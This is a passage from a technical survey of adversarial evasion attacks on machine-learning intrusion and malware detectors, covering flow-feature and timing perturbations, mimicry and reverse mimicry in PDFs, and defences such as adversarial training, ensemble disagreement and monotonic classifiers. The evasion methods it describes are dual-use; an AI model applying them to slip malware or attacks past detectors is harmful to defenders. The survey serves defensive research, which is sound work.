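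*A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats five features as directly changeable: the number of packets in each direction, the total bytes in each direction and the duration. It recalculates the dependent features from these five. Even this may overstate the attacker's control, since the other computer sends the packets in one direction and the attacker can influence them only indirectly.

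Suppose a flow has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a duration of 2 seconds. The attacker adds 10 packets of 100 bytes each and stretches the flow to 4 seconds. The flow now has 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, so the mean packet size must fall from 500 to 300 bytes and the byte rate from 2,500 to 1,500 per second. The packet rate stays at 5 per second. A feature vector with the new totals and the old mean would describe an impossible flow, and a check on these relationships would reject it.

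Other features cannot change much without ending the attack. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists what several kinds of attack must preserve. A fast denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests, needs a high rate, certain packet flags and fixed content. A slow one, which ties up a server with unfinished requests, needs a low rate. An SQL injection, which hides database commands in a web request, must preserve only its content.

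Mimicry should therefore be easier for an SQL injection than for a flood. An SQL injection can copy the timing of ordinary traffic and still do its damage, because the damage comes from its commands, which flow statistics do not record. A flood needs a high packet rate, so it would stop working if it copied the rate of ordinary browsing.

### Five changeable features out of 41

Sheatsley and colleagues tested how much these restrictions protect a classifier. They used NSL-KDD, a standard dataset that describes each network connection with 41 features, and adapted the sparse attack JSMA. Their version allowed a feature to accompany a protocol only if the two had appeared together in the training data. When the attack switched a connection's service to one that required a different protocol, it also changed the protocol and set incompatible features to zero.

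In one run, the attack disguised 99 to 100% of the malicious connections it tried, changing about four values in each. But the classifier was weak even before the attack, mislabelling 2,532 of 6,416 malicious connections as benign.

Sheatsley and colleagues then locked randomly chosen features so that the attack could not change them. They made more than 17 million attempts, using 55,723 combinations of locked features and 317 malicious connections that the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. The success rate began to fall once the attack could change only about 12 features. When it could change only five, slightly under half of the attempts succeeded.

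Locking most features is therefore a poor defence for this classifier. But the result is an average over random feature sets, and a real attacker's five features are not random. Some sets presumably contained a feature that could change the label by itself, while others contained nothing useful.

One of the most common changes in the main experiment was to set the service to IRC, an old chat system. This was very effective because IRC connections in the data were overwhelmingly benign. The change obeyed the protocol rules, but an attack on a web server cannot simply become a chat connection and still reach that server. Sheatsley and colleagues changed only feature vectors, and they acknowledge how hard it is to confirm that an altered attack would still work.

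If many attacks made the same change, it would be easy to notice. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for the features that attacks change most often. Attackers could respond by choosing less influential features, but they would have to change more of them.

### From feature vectors to real traffic

Many studies alter feature vectors with fewer restrictions. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) used evolutionary and deep-learning methods to alter vectors from NSL-KDD and another dataset, causing high error rates in eleven kinds of classifier. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) also changed flow features without protocol restrictions. They interpret their results as evidence of a weakness in the model and do not assume that each altered vector could occur as traffic.

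You et al. avoid inconsistent features by designing a flow one packet at a time. A learning program chooses each packet's header length, payload length, flags and the gap since the last packet. The flow statistics are calculated from these packets, so the totals and averages always agree. The program earns rewards for evading the classifier and preserving what the attack needs, such as a high rate. It succeeded 92.78% of the time on average across three datasets.

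Such flows could plausibly occur on a network, so this is stronger evidence than an attack on freely altered vectors. However, the attacker needs feedback from the intrusion detection system. The rules about rate, flags and content are only a substitute for testing whether the attack does damage, since a flow could satisfy all of them and still fail against a real server.

An attacker who controls only the timing of packets can also change a classifier's features substantially. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies intrusion detection systems for industrial networks that count packets in fixed time windows. Suppose each window lasts one second and packets arrive at 0.20, 0.50, 0.97, 0.98 and 1.40 seconds. The first window contains four packets and the second contains one. Delaying the third and fourth packets by 0.04 seconds changes the counts to two and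 three, so a small perturbation of the traffic halves one feature and triples the other.

The attack moves packets across the nearest window boundary while keeping each shift within the flow's usual variation in timing. It leaves the packets' contents and order unchanged, so an attacker who controls the sending computer could plausibly use it. It made detection worse for flows with enough packets near the boundaries but had almost no effect on others. An attack that repeatedly queried the classifier succeeded more often.

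Ennaji and colleagues contrast their method with earlier mimicry attacks, which learn benign timing from a recording of normal traffic and copy it. Their attack does not need such a recording. The experiments they describe compare it with random timing changes and the query-based attack, so they do not establish whether small shifts or copied benign timing would be harder to detect.

### Adversarial-example detectors on network data

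*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) tests two adversarial-example detectors against altered packet timing. The intrusion detection system turns 235 packets into an image, with one row per packet and one column per bit, and flags images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. The attack changes only the 32 columns that encode the time between packets.

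The first detector measures what share of the reconstruction error lies in those columns:

*S* = error in the timing columns / total error

For traffic from cameras, *S* averaged about 0.04 before the attack and 0.32 after it. With a threshold of 0.16, the detector caught 38,947 of 39,058 altered images from all devices and flagged only two unaltered ones. For two kinds of attack on a smart light bulb, it caught only 28% and 24%.

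However, this test used altered images held in the computer's memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as ordinary packet files and read it back, the reconstruction error returned almost to its original level, so the intrusion detection system would have caught the attack. Packet files store times in whole microseconds, and time cannot run backwards, so saving the traffic undid much of the change.

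The second detector looked for unusual timing in the saved files and caught 1,323 of 1,342 altered samples, with one false positive. The first detector had caught samples with an effective disguise, but most of that disguise was lost in conversion to the real packets that the second detector caught. Neither detector was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Bunzel and Siwakoti warn that an attacker could evade both by keeping the timing close to that of benign traffic and changing other features.

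*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing ordinary shifts with realistic replacement values. Its attack alters a limited set of flow features, then uses a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic data) to make the result more like real traffic. The paper compares this attack with standard ones such as FGSM, which shifted features by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

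They tested two adversarial-example detectors, MANDA and the density and uncertainty detector by Feinman and colleagues. MANDA looks for flows that lie near the classifier's decision boundary or whose label does not fit their position among the training data. The table gives the area under the curve for each detector and the accuracy of the simplest classifier under attack.

| Dataset | Density and uncertainty: FGSM | Density and uncertainty: NetDiffuser | MANDA: FGSM | MANDA: NetDiffuser | Classifier accuracy: FGSM | Classifier accuracy: NetDiffuser |
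|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 99.9% | 50.2% | 91.8% | 75.8% | 16.4% | 65.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 99.0% | 52.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 5.6% | 70.1% |
| CICDDoS2019 | 94.1% | 63.2% | 99.3% | 92.2% | 1.3% | 94.9% |

The density and uncertainty detector did little better than guessing against NetDiffuser on two of the datasets, as one would expect if the altered values resemble real traffic. MANDA's detection performance fell less.

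But NetDiffuser also fooled the classifier much less often. On CICDDoS2019, accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 94.9%. Its altered data also stayed much closer to the original data. On UNSW-NB15, the measured distance between the original and altered distributions was 0.019 for NetDiffuser and 0.152 for FGSM. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of replacing features from that of making a smaller change. It supports the claim that realistic values are harder to detect, but provides little evidence on whether a large replacement is harder to detect than a small shift.

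When MANDA removed suspicious flows before classification, accuracy on UNSW-NB15 was lower under NetDiffuser (46.8%) than under FGSM (62.2%). The filter caused part of the loss under NetDiffuser, since accuracy was 65.7% without it. On CICIDS2017, accuracy with the filter was almost equal, at 70.3% under NetDiffuser and 71.0% under FGSM.

NetDiffuser also works on feature vectors, so its results may not carry over to real traffic. It selects features to change partly because they correlate weakly with others, but strict constraints can still link weakly correlated features. For example, it treats minimum packet length as relatively independent, but a flow's minimum packet length can't exceed its mean packet length.

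## Whether training on small perturbations protects against replacement

A defender can make the classifier itself harder to fool instead of adding a detector for adversarial examples. The usual method, adversarial training, adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Grosse and colleagues instead label such inputs as a separate outlier class. Gimenez and colleagues object that such general defences only handle small changes, and propose classifiers that are robust by construction. Several experiments have tested whether training on small changes still gives some protection against large ones.

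### What the training covers

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, write adversarial training as

min over *φ* of E[ max over *x′* in Δ(*x*) of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training input, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the classifier, with parameters *φ*. The loss *L* grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, E is the average over the training data, and Δ(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* the attacker may produce. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any of these versions causes. The outer minimum means that training adjusts *φ* to make the average of these highest losses as small as possible.

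Protection against replacement depends on what Δ(*x*) contains. If it contains only shifts of up to 0.04 per feature, training never includes the network flow from the earlier examples with its mean gap changed to 0.90. The classifier might still label that version correctly, but only a separate test would show this.

Even inside Δ(*x*), training gives evidence and not proof, because finding the worst version exactly is usually too hard. Most researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps:

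*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + *α* sign(∇*J*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾)))

PGD changes the input in steps of size *α* to increase *J*, usually the classifier's loss. If a step goes outside the limit, Π moves the result back inside. A better search might find a harmful version that PGD missed.

Random forests and some other classifiers have no gradient to follow. Defenders can instead attack the trained classifier, add the altered malware to the training data with the label "malicious", retrain, and repeat until the attack produces no new examples.

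### Certified radius

Certification uses a proof instead of a search for adversarial examples. If a classifier has a certified radius *r* at an input *x*, it gives the same label to every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*.

For a linear score, the L2 radius is the distance between the score and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. The invented classifier with the score 40(*x₁* + *x₂* − *x₃* − *x₄*) − 50 has a weight vector of length 80. The malicious input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) scored 6, so its radius is 6/80 = 0.075. Shifting all four features by 0.04 is a change of 0.08, just outside the radius, and it changed the classification. Replacing *x₁* with 0.1 is a change of 0.8, more than ten times the radius. A change outside the radius can be harmless. Lowering *x₃* from 0.1 to 0 is a change of 0.1, but it raises the malicious score to 10.

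Neural networks need a different method, such as randomized smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input and uses the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of all noisy copies would get that label, the label cannot change within an L2 radius of *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Adding one permission to an Android app changes a yes/no feature by 1, so even a single swap falls outside this radius.

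A certificate can cover replacement if it counts changed features instead. Sec-SVM, the Android classifier by Demontis and colleagues, provides such a certificate because its weights are limited. In the earlier example, no set of five feature changes could make the malicious app pass as benign.

### Small shifts and altered program files

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) trained a Windows malware classifier against two very different attacks, then tested each defence against both. The classifier reads a program's bytes as an image. To keep up with new malware, they updated it every month using programs from March to May 2024 and 500 recent ones, then tested it on the following month's malware.

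The first attack was PGD with full access to the classifier. It shifted each pixel by at most 2 or 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the altered image did not have to correspond to a working program.

The second attack, MalGuise, changes the program file. It reroutes some of the program's function calls through added code, which makes the original call and contains instructions that have no effect. It uses the classifier's score to choose which calls to reroute, and could enlarge the file by at most 5%. Because MalGuise adds code as well as rerouting calls, the experiment tests file-level change in general, not replacement alone.

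The table gives each attack's success rate, averaged over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The last column is the share of unaltered malware that the classifier caught.

| Adversarial training | PGD, up to 2 | PGD, up to 8 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD up to 2, recent programs only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
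| PGD up to 2, older and recent programs | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each defence worked against the attack used to train it, but not against the other attack. Even within one kind of attack, the classifier that resisted shifts of up to 2 usually failed against shifts of up to 8. Training on shifts of up to 8 reduced that failure rate to 12.1%, but the classifier then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

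The evidence that PGD training fails against MalGuise is weaker than the evidence for the reverse. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time without any defence, which left little room for improvement, and its success varied more between months than between most of the classifiers. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that the image network largely ignores small local changes. MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time when they ran it on a classifier that reads raw bytes. Repeating the comparison on that classifier would be more informative.

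The lowest MalGuise rate is also misleading by itself. Adding altered versions of older malware to the training data reduced the rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the resulting classifier missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 0.76.

### Unrealistic training examples

Realistic training examples can be slow to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) needed about 45 seconds to make each altered malware file and 0.002 seconds to make a PGD example. They tested whether training on quickly made, unrealistic examples could protect classifiers of text, botnet traffic (from networks of hijacked computers) and Windows malware against realistic attacks.

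For text, the unrealistic attack swapped letters inside influential words, and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with others of similar meaning. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic attack was PGD, and the realistic one was FENCE, which keeps related features such as packet and byte counts consistent. For malware, the unrealistic attack was again PGD, and the realistic one was AIMED, which alters real files and runs them to check that they still work.

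The table shows the percentage of realistic adversarial examples that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Data | No adversarial training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News articles | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet: Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
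| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for the protected botnet classifiers, about 95% to 99.7%, but the improvement on Neris is large either way.

The botnet test comes closest to showing whether training on small perturbations protects against sparse replacement. PGD, the attack used in training, shifted every changeable feature, nearly all of them slightly, while FENCE, the attack used in testing, made large changes to only two. The training still protected the classifier. But both attacks had the same L2 limit and made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. FENCE's examples therefore lay within the region that PGD had searched during training.

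For malware, increasing the number of unrealistic training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference, and neither did using an attack that kept some features consistent but could not guarantee a working file. The text results don't separate perturbation from replacement, because a misspelling and a synonym both replace the original word.

### Fixing the features that malware needs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, added a simple constraint to training on altered feature vectors. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would disable the malware. In a PDF file, one example is the feature that records a script set to run when the file opens. Their simulated attacker minimises

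*Q*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *λ* Σ(*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*)², with *xᵢ* = *mᵢ* for every conserved feature

where *f* is the malicious score, *m* is the original malicious vector and *λ* sets the penalty for changes. For yes/no features, the sum is just the number of features changed, so these training examples already contain replaced values. The formula also has no fixed limit, so an example can move far from the original if that lowers the score enough.

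They tested the classifiers with EvadeML, an attack that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files and checks that the malicious behaviour survives. The table shows how many of 100 malicious files each classifier still detected.

| Classifier | No adversarial training | Altered vectors | Altered vectors, conserved features fixed | Files altered by EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (yes/no features of file structure) | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
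| Hidost (yes/no features of file structure) | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFrate copy, numeric features | 2 | 100 | not tested | 96 |
| PDFrate copy, yes/no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

The constraint required little knowledge of the malware, since only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features and 7 of Hidost's 961 were conserved. Without the constraint, the simulated attacker can remove the malicious script and the result still counts as malware. Training on such examples probably makes the classifier give less weight to features that a real attacker has to keep.

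A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware even at a threshold that flagged 4% of benign files as malware.

Training on files generated by EvadeML worked well against EvadeML but often failed against other attacks. MalGAN, which adds features from benign files, evaded most of the resulting classifiers every time, but it never evaded classifiers trained on altered feature vectors with the conserved features held fixed. For the PDFrate copies, training on altered vectors also protected against a stronger form of the mimicry attack.

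Another attack hid the conserved features from the software that computes them. A classifier that relied only on those features caught none of the resulting files, but the yes/no PDFrate copy trained with the constraint caught 98%, evidently because it had learned to use other features too. Training on altered vectors also made several of the classifiers catch less unaltered malware at very low false positive rates.

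### Retraining on Android apps

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, ran a similar comparison on Android apps. They retrained classifiers on feature vectors altered by two methods. One was the search that Tong and colleagues had used, without the constraint on conserved features, and the other pushed randomly chosen features to their lowest or highest values. They then attacked the classifiers with altered apps. These are the numbers caught out of 100:

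| Classifier | Change to the app | Before retraining | Retrained on searched vectors | Retrained on random extremes | Retrained on the same app changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | hide suspicious calls and text | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Drebin | encrypt text | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin | hide permission requests | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid | move code at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
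| MaMaDroid | move code using statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Drebin's features are yes/no values, so both kinds of altered vector already contained full swaps. The gap in its results is between unrealistic and realistic replacement, and is weak evidence about small shifts. For a neural network trained on the same features, retraining on vectors found by search reduced the number of apps caught from 61 to 50 when the attack hid permission requests.

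MaMaDroid's numeric features describe how often code in one part of an app calls code in another. The search changed these values in steps of 0.01, while the random method pushed them to extremes. Training on either kind of change did not help against an attack that moved code between parts of the app, which lowers some values while raising others. Since both failed, the size of the training changes can't be the whole explanation.

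Retraining a detector on one set of real changes to apps did not always help it against another set either. Retraining Drebin on apps with encrypted text did not make it better at catching apps that hid a random selection of their permission requests.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Dyrmishi and colleagues compared their training examples with the realistic attacks in two ways. Cosine similarity measures whether two changes point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same and 0 meaning unrelated. They also measured how far an attack moves an input:

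distance ratio = *D*(*x*, *x∗*) / *D*(*x*, *b*)

Here *D* is the Euclidean distance, *x∗* is the adversarial example, and *b* is the nearest unaltered input that the classifier correctly places in the class the attacker wants.

For botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE changed the features in similar directions, with average similarities between 0.88 and 0.97. On Neris, the distance ratios were 0.12 for PGD and 0.49 for FENCE. For Windows malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the ratios were 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for the realistic attack, which therefore moved the files about 2,000 times as far as the training examples. The failure on malware is therefore what one would expect from the min-max formula. Raising PGD's limit would not have solved the problem, because its perturbations stopped growing once the limit reached 0.1.

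Matching the direction and distance does not always give full protection. In the text experiments, the misspelling and synonym attacks were close on both measures, but the misspelled examples covered a smaller region, and training on them gave only partial protection.

Even when the defender trains on the right set of changes, protection depends on how well the training attack searches that set. McFadden and colleagues trained Android classifiers on two attacks that add code from the same collection of benign pieces. The attack by Pierazzi and colleagues picks the pieces that lower the classifier's score most, while REPLICANT learns from experience which pieces to combine. Training on REPLICANT's examples kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%, while training on Pierazzi's attack left classifiers more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute this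 to the variety of REPLICANT's examples, which they collected throughout 15 rounds of training. The protection weakened when attackers could use pieces of code that the defender had not trained on.

Rullo (2026) takes the stricter view in *Phantomware* that adversarial training works only against the specific pattern of changes used in training. The results for MalGuise and MaMaDroid fit this view, but the PDF experiments contradict it. In those experiments, training on simulated changes protected classifiers against several attacks not used in training, apparently because the simulated attacker could change almost anything except what the malware needed to work.

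Mixing different kinds of change also widens the training set. In *ATWM*, Li, Zhang and Guo (2023) replaced and inserted bytes at random positions in Windows programs, using both random values and values computed to mislead the classifier. They report better protection against three attacks with no loss of accuracy on unaltered files.

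## Defences designed for replacement

Adversarial training needs examples of the attacks it is meant to stop. Several other defences rely on traits that many replacement attacks share, such as leaving part of the malicious file unchanged or hiding it behind added benign content.

### Disagreement between trees

Mimicry brought most files' PDFrate scores (the share of decision trees that vote "malicious") below the usual threshold of 50%, but most benign files score below 25%. Smutz and Stavrou (2015), in *Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis*, used this gap to identify labels that should not be trusted. If *v* is the share of malicious votes, the agreement between the trees is

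*A* = 2|*v* − 0.5|

which is 1 when the vote is unanimous and 0 when it is tied. If *A* is below 0.5, the classifier returns "uncertain" instead of a label. A file with 34% malicious votes has an agreement of 0.32, so it no longer passes as benign.

Smutz and Stavrou repeated the attacks of Šrndić and Laskov and also tested reverse mimicry files made by Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto. Each row covers 100 malicious files, and PDFrate was trained on 10,000 documents.

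| Attack | Labelled benign | Uncertain | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicry, attacker knows the features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Mimicry, features and type of classifier | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Mimicry, features and training data | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Mimicry, all three | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Gradient attack, features and training data | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Reverse mimicry, embedded program | 77 | 23 | 0 |
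| Reverse mimicry, embedded PDF | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Reverse mimicry, injected script | 30 | 70 | 0 |

Mimicry changes only some features, so trees that rely on the others can still vote "malicious". Reverse mimicry adds so little to a benign file that most trees often agree on the wrong label.

A version of PDFrate trained on more than 100,000 documents did better. It labelled none of the embedded programs or injected scripts benign, but it still labelled 81 of the 100 embedded PDFs benign. Its operators had retrained it after Maiorca and colleagues submitted their files to the service, so a new attack might have fared better. The embedded PDFs were inside compressed data that PDFrate does not read. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the inner file and scored it separately, both versions gave it a score of at least 97.6%.

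They evaluated the check using 6,000 malicious and 6,000 benign files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. With the larger training set, the check reduced misses from 3.57% to 1.58% and false positives from 0.22% to 0.08%, but it left 3.68% of all files uncertain, including 2.7% of the benign ones. At that rate, an organisation that scans 100,000 benign PDFs a day would have to examine about 2,700 of them in some other way.

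Raising the required agreement catches more attacks but increases this burden. Without the check, 84 of 100 files from one mimicry attack got past the larger version. Requiring agreement of 0.5 reduced that to 7, and requiring 0.8 let none through but marked 22.6% of the VirusTotal files as uncertain.

Because the agreement depends only on the score, any change that pushes the score below 25% defeats both the classifier and the check. A third of the mimicry files scored below 25% when the attacker knew everything about PDFrate.

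The idea also works with other classifiers. A single support vector machine gave files altered by the gradient attack an average malicious probability of 8.9%. Smutz and Stavrou replaced it with 100 machines, each trained on a random 10% of the features. For two versions of the attack, this ensemble labelled 99 and 92 of 100 files malicious or uncertain. When each machine used 12.5% of the features, those numbers fell to 5 and 1. With 5%, the ensemble recognised only 2 of 100 benign files as benign. Smutz and Stavrou argue that an ensemble has no single boundary for a gradient attack to follow, but they did not try an attack designed against the ensemble.

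*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) combines disagreement between models with measures of confidence to decide which malware labels need human review. On 152,000 samples, the system sent 6.88% to review, and 99.86% of the labels it accepted were correct. On the hardest of the three datasets, it sent 40% to review. A separate trigger for severe disagreement never fired. It required disagreement, defined as 1 minus the share of models that chose the most common label, to be above 0.5. This was impossible because there were only two labels, so the most common one always had at least half the votes.

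Nti's attacks were mostly small perturbations, with shifts of 0.02 per feature, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks on the complete system to future work. Its results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that replace features.

### Consistency checks

Replacing one value without changing related values can produce a rare or impossible combination, as replacing only *x₁* did in the invented four-feature classifier. A consistency check tests for such combinations.

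Sheatsley and colleagues show how to learn the necessary rules for network connections from training data. They first choose features, such as the protocol, whose values restrict other features. Each rule has the form

*xₖ* ⇒ (*x₁* ∈ *Y₁*) ∧ (*x₂* ∈ *Y₂*) ∧ …

where *xₖ* is the restricting feature and each *Yᵢ* is the set of values that feature *i* may then take. For example, a TCP connection must have a port number from 1 to 65,535, and a UDP connection cannot have TCP flags.

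Their attack obeyed these rules, so a check based on them would have passed every adversarial example the attack produced. Such a check could stop a careless swap, but not an attacker who also changes the related features. It would also reject legitimate connections whose combination of values was missing from the training data.

Many of the mismatches such a check would catch are harmless. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes an attack that freely changed feature vectors and failed only 0.62% of the time on average. After the vectors were converted into real PDF files, the attack failed 94.25% of the time, largely because the changes often broke the malware. A high detection rate on altered vectors may therefore include many vectors that no attacker could use.

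Comparing two descriptions of the same object could be more effective. In Šrndić and Laskov's altered example file, a text search would find 86 fonts, but a program that opened the file like a PDF reader would find none of the added ones. The counts would differ even if 86 were an ordinary number of fonts. To make them match, the attacker would have to add real content, which is harder.

Redundant features give a defender more to compare. PDFrate's accuracy stopped improving at about 130 features, but Smutz and Stavrou suggest that overlapping features still made mimicry harder, because changing one feature also changed others.

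A defender can also compare a program's structure with its behaviour. The benign code that Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted into malicious apps never ran, so it would not appear in a record of the running app. But legitimate apps often contain unused code too, so flagging it would cause false positives. Gimenez and colleagues point out that running programs takes more time and equipment, and that malware can stay inactive if it detects a test environment.

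### Monotonic classifiers

Hiding malware behind added benign content works only if the addition can lower the malicious score. In a monotonic classifier, the score *f* never falls when a feature value rises. Let φ(*P*) be the feature vector of a malicious file *P*, let *P′* be the same file with content added, and let τ be the threshold for labelling a file malicious. If added content can only raise feature values, the proof takes two lines:

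φ(*P*) ≤ φ(*P′*), so *f*(φ(*P*)) ≤ *f*(φ(*P′*))

if *f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ, then *f*(φ(*P′*)) ≥ τ

Adding content therefore cannot hide a file that the classifier already catches. This guarantee does not cover removing content, which can lower feature values and, with them, the score.

The three-word spam filter from the earlier example becomes monotonic if every factor below 1 is raised to 1. Adding "meeting" and "attached" then leaves the odds of spam at 64 to 1. But replacing "loan" with "credit" and "free" with "complimentary" still lowers them to 3 to 1, and the message gets through. The change also makes the filter label some legitimate messages as spam. A legitimate message containing "loan", "free", "meeting" and "attached" used to have odds of 2 to 1, below the limit of 10 to 1, but now has odds of 32 to 1.

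Herzog and colleagues measured this drawback on Android apps. Their classifier, MalSets, turns each permission, API call or other item into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number in each position across all items. Two items with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4) give (0.9, 0.4). Adding a third, (0.3, 0.7), changes the result to (0.9, 0.7). The malicious score is a weighted sum of these maximums with no negative weights, so adding items cannot lower it.

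They tested classifiers on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating them every month. The table gives the F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of flagged apps that are malware.

| Type of classifier | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotonic version |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
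| Neural network on Drebin features | 37.5 | 13.1 |

An attacker who had full knowledge of the classifier and could add up to 100 pieces of benign code evaded each ordinary version at least 96.5% of the time. None of the five attacks tested evaded a monotonic version. Herzog and colleagues calculated how each piece of code would change the features but did not build the altered apps.

Part of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, a monotonic classifier must rate the benign app as at least as malicious. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of malware when the classifier used 10,000 chosen features, but only 3% when it used every item in the app, as MalSets does. They leave attacks that remove malicious features as an open problem.

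*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* tested removal, treating a PDF file as a tree whose branches hold its contents. For 99% of malicious test files, no insertion could change a monotonic classifier's label. But only 7.7% of the files were guaranteed to keep their label if any one branch was deleted, and none were if any two were deleted. The classifier also mislabelled 1.78% of benign files, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network.

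An existing attack that inserted, deleted and replaced content at random made little progress against this classifier, because the random changes sometimes deleted the exploit. The paper's adaptive attack instead moved the exploit to another place in the file where it would still run, and deleted what remained at the old location. This attack evaded the classifier with every file, using at most ten feature changes and in one case a single change.

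A neural network trained to resist both insertions and deletions was more robust. It still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of an adaptive attack, but its false positive rate was 1.89%, as high as the monotonic classifier's.

Monotonicity gives some protection against reverse mimicry, since a benign document with a payload inside scores at least as high as the payload's features would alone. The ordinary neural network caught none of 250 such files. The monotonic classifier caught 48.8% and missed the rest, presumably because their payloads had too few suspicious features to reach the threshold alone.

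### Features that an attacker can only raise

The proof also depends on how software computes the features. Adding text to a program lowers the proportion of every byte value absent from the new text, so an attacker can evade even a monotonic classifier if its features include proportions or averages. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. A monotonic classifier using only such features is certifiably robust, as long as the assumption about what attackers can change is correct.

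They also prove a converse, that any classifier robust to a given set of changes can be rewritten as a transformation of the features followed by a monotonic classifier. The right transformation can handle some replacements. If an attacker swaps a call to the function CreateFile for one to CreateFileEx, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. Their sum stays the same, so a classifier that uses the sum instead of the separate counts gives the same output.

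ERDALT, their second design, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Let *δ* be the change that one modification makes to the feature vector. Training looks for a linear transformation *L* with *L*(*δ*) ≥ 0 for every known *δ*, and feeds its output to a monotonic classifier. If an attacker makes several of these changes, then

*L*(φ(*P′*)) − *L*(φ(*P*)) = *L*(*δ₁*) + *L*(*δ₂*) + … ≥ 0

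so the malicious score cannot fall. The guarantee requires a complete list of possible changes. In practice ERDALT has only examples, and a new kind of swap could still lower the score.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each classifier had caught. The last column is the share of programs that no attack disguised.

| Classifier | Features | Area under the curve | Resisted all attacks |
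|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Boosted trees | EMBER, only those that known attacks never lowered | 93.8% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Making the classifier monotonic did not help with the full EMBER features, because attackers could lower many of them. Most of the improvement came from choosing better features, and ordinary boosted trees with the right ones resisted every attack. This does not prove that the trees are robust, because the attacks came from a standard software package, used only the classifier's output and were limited to 60 seconds each. A more determined attacker might do better. The monotonic classifier with 40 features has a guarantee, but its area under the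 curve of 76.2% is too low for most practical uses.

### Voting on file fragments

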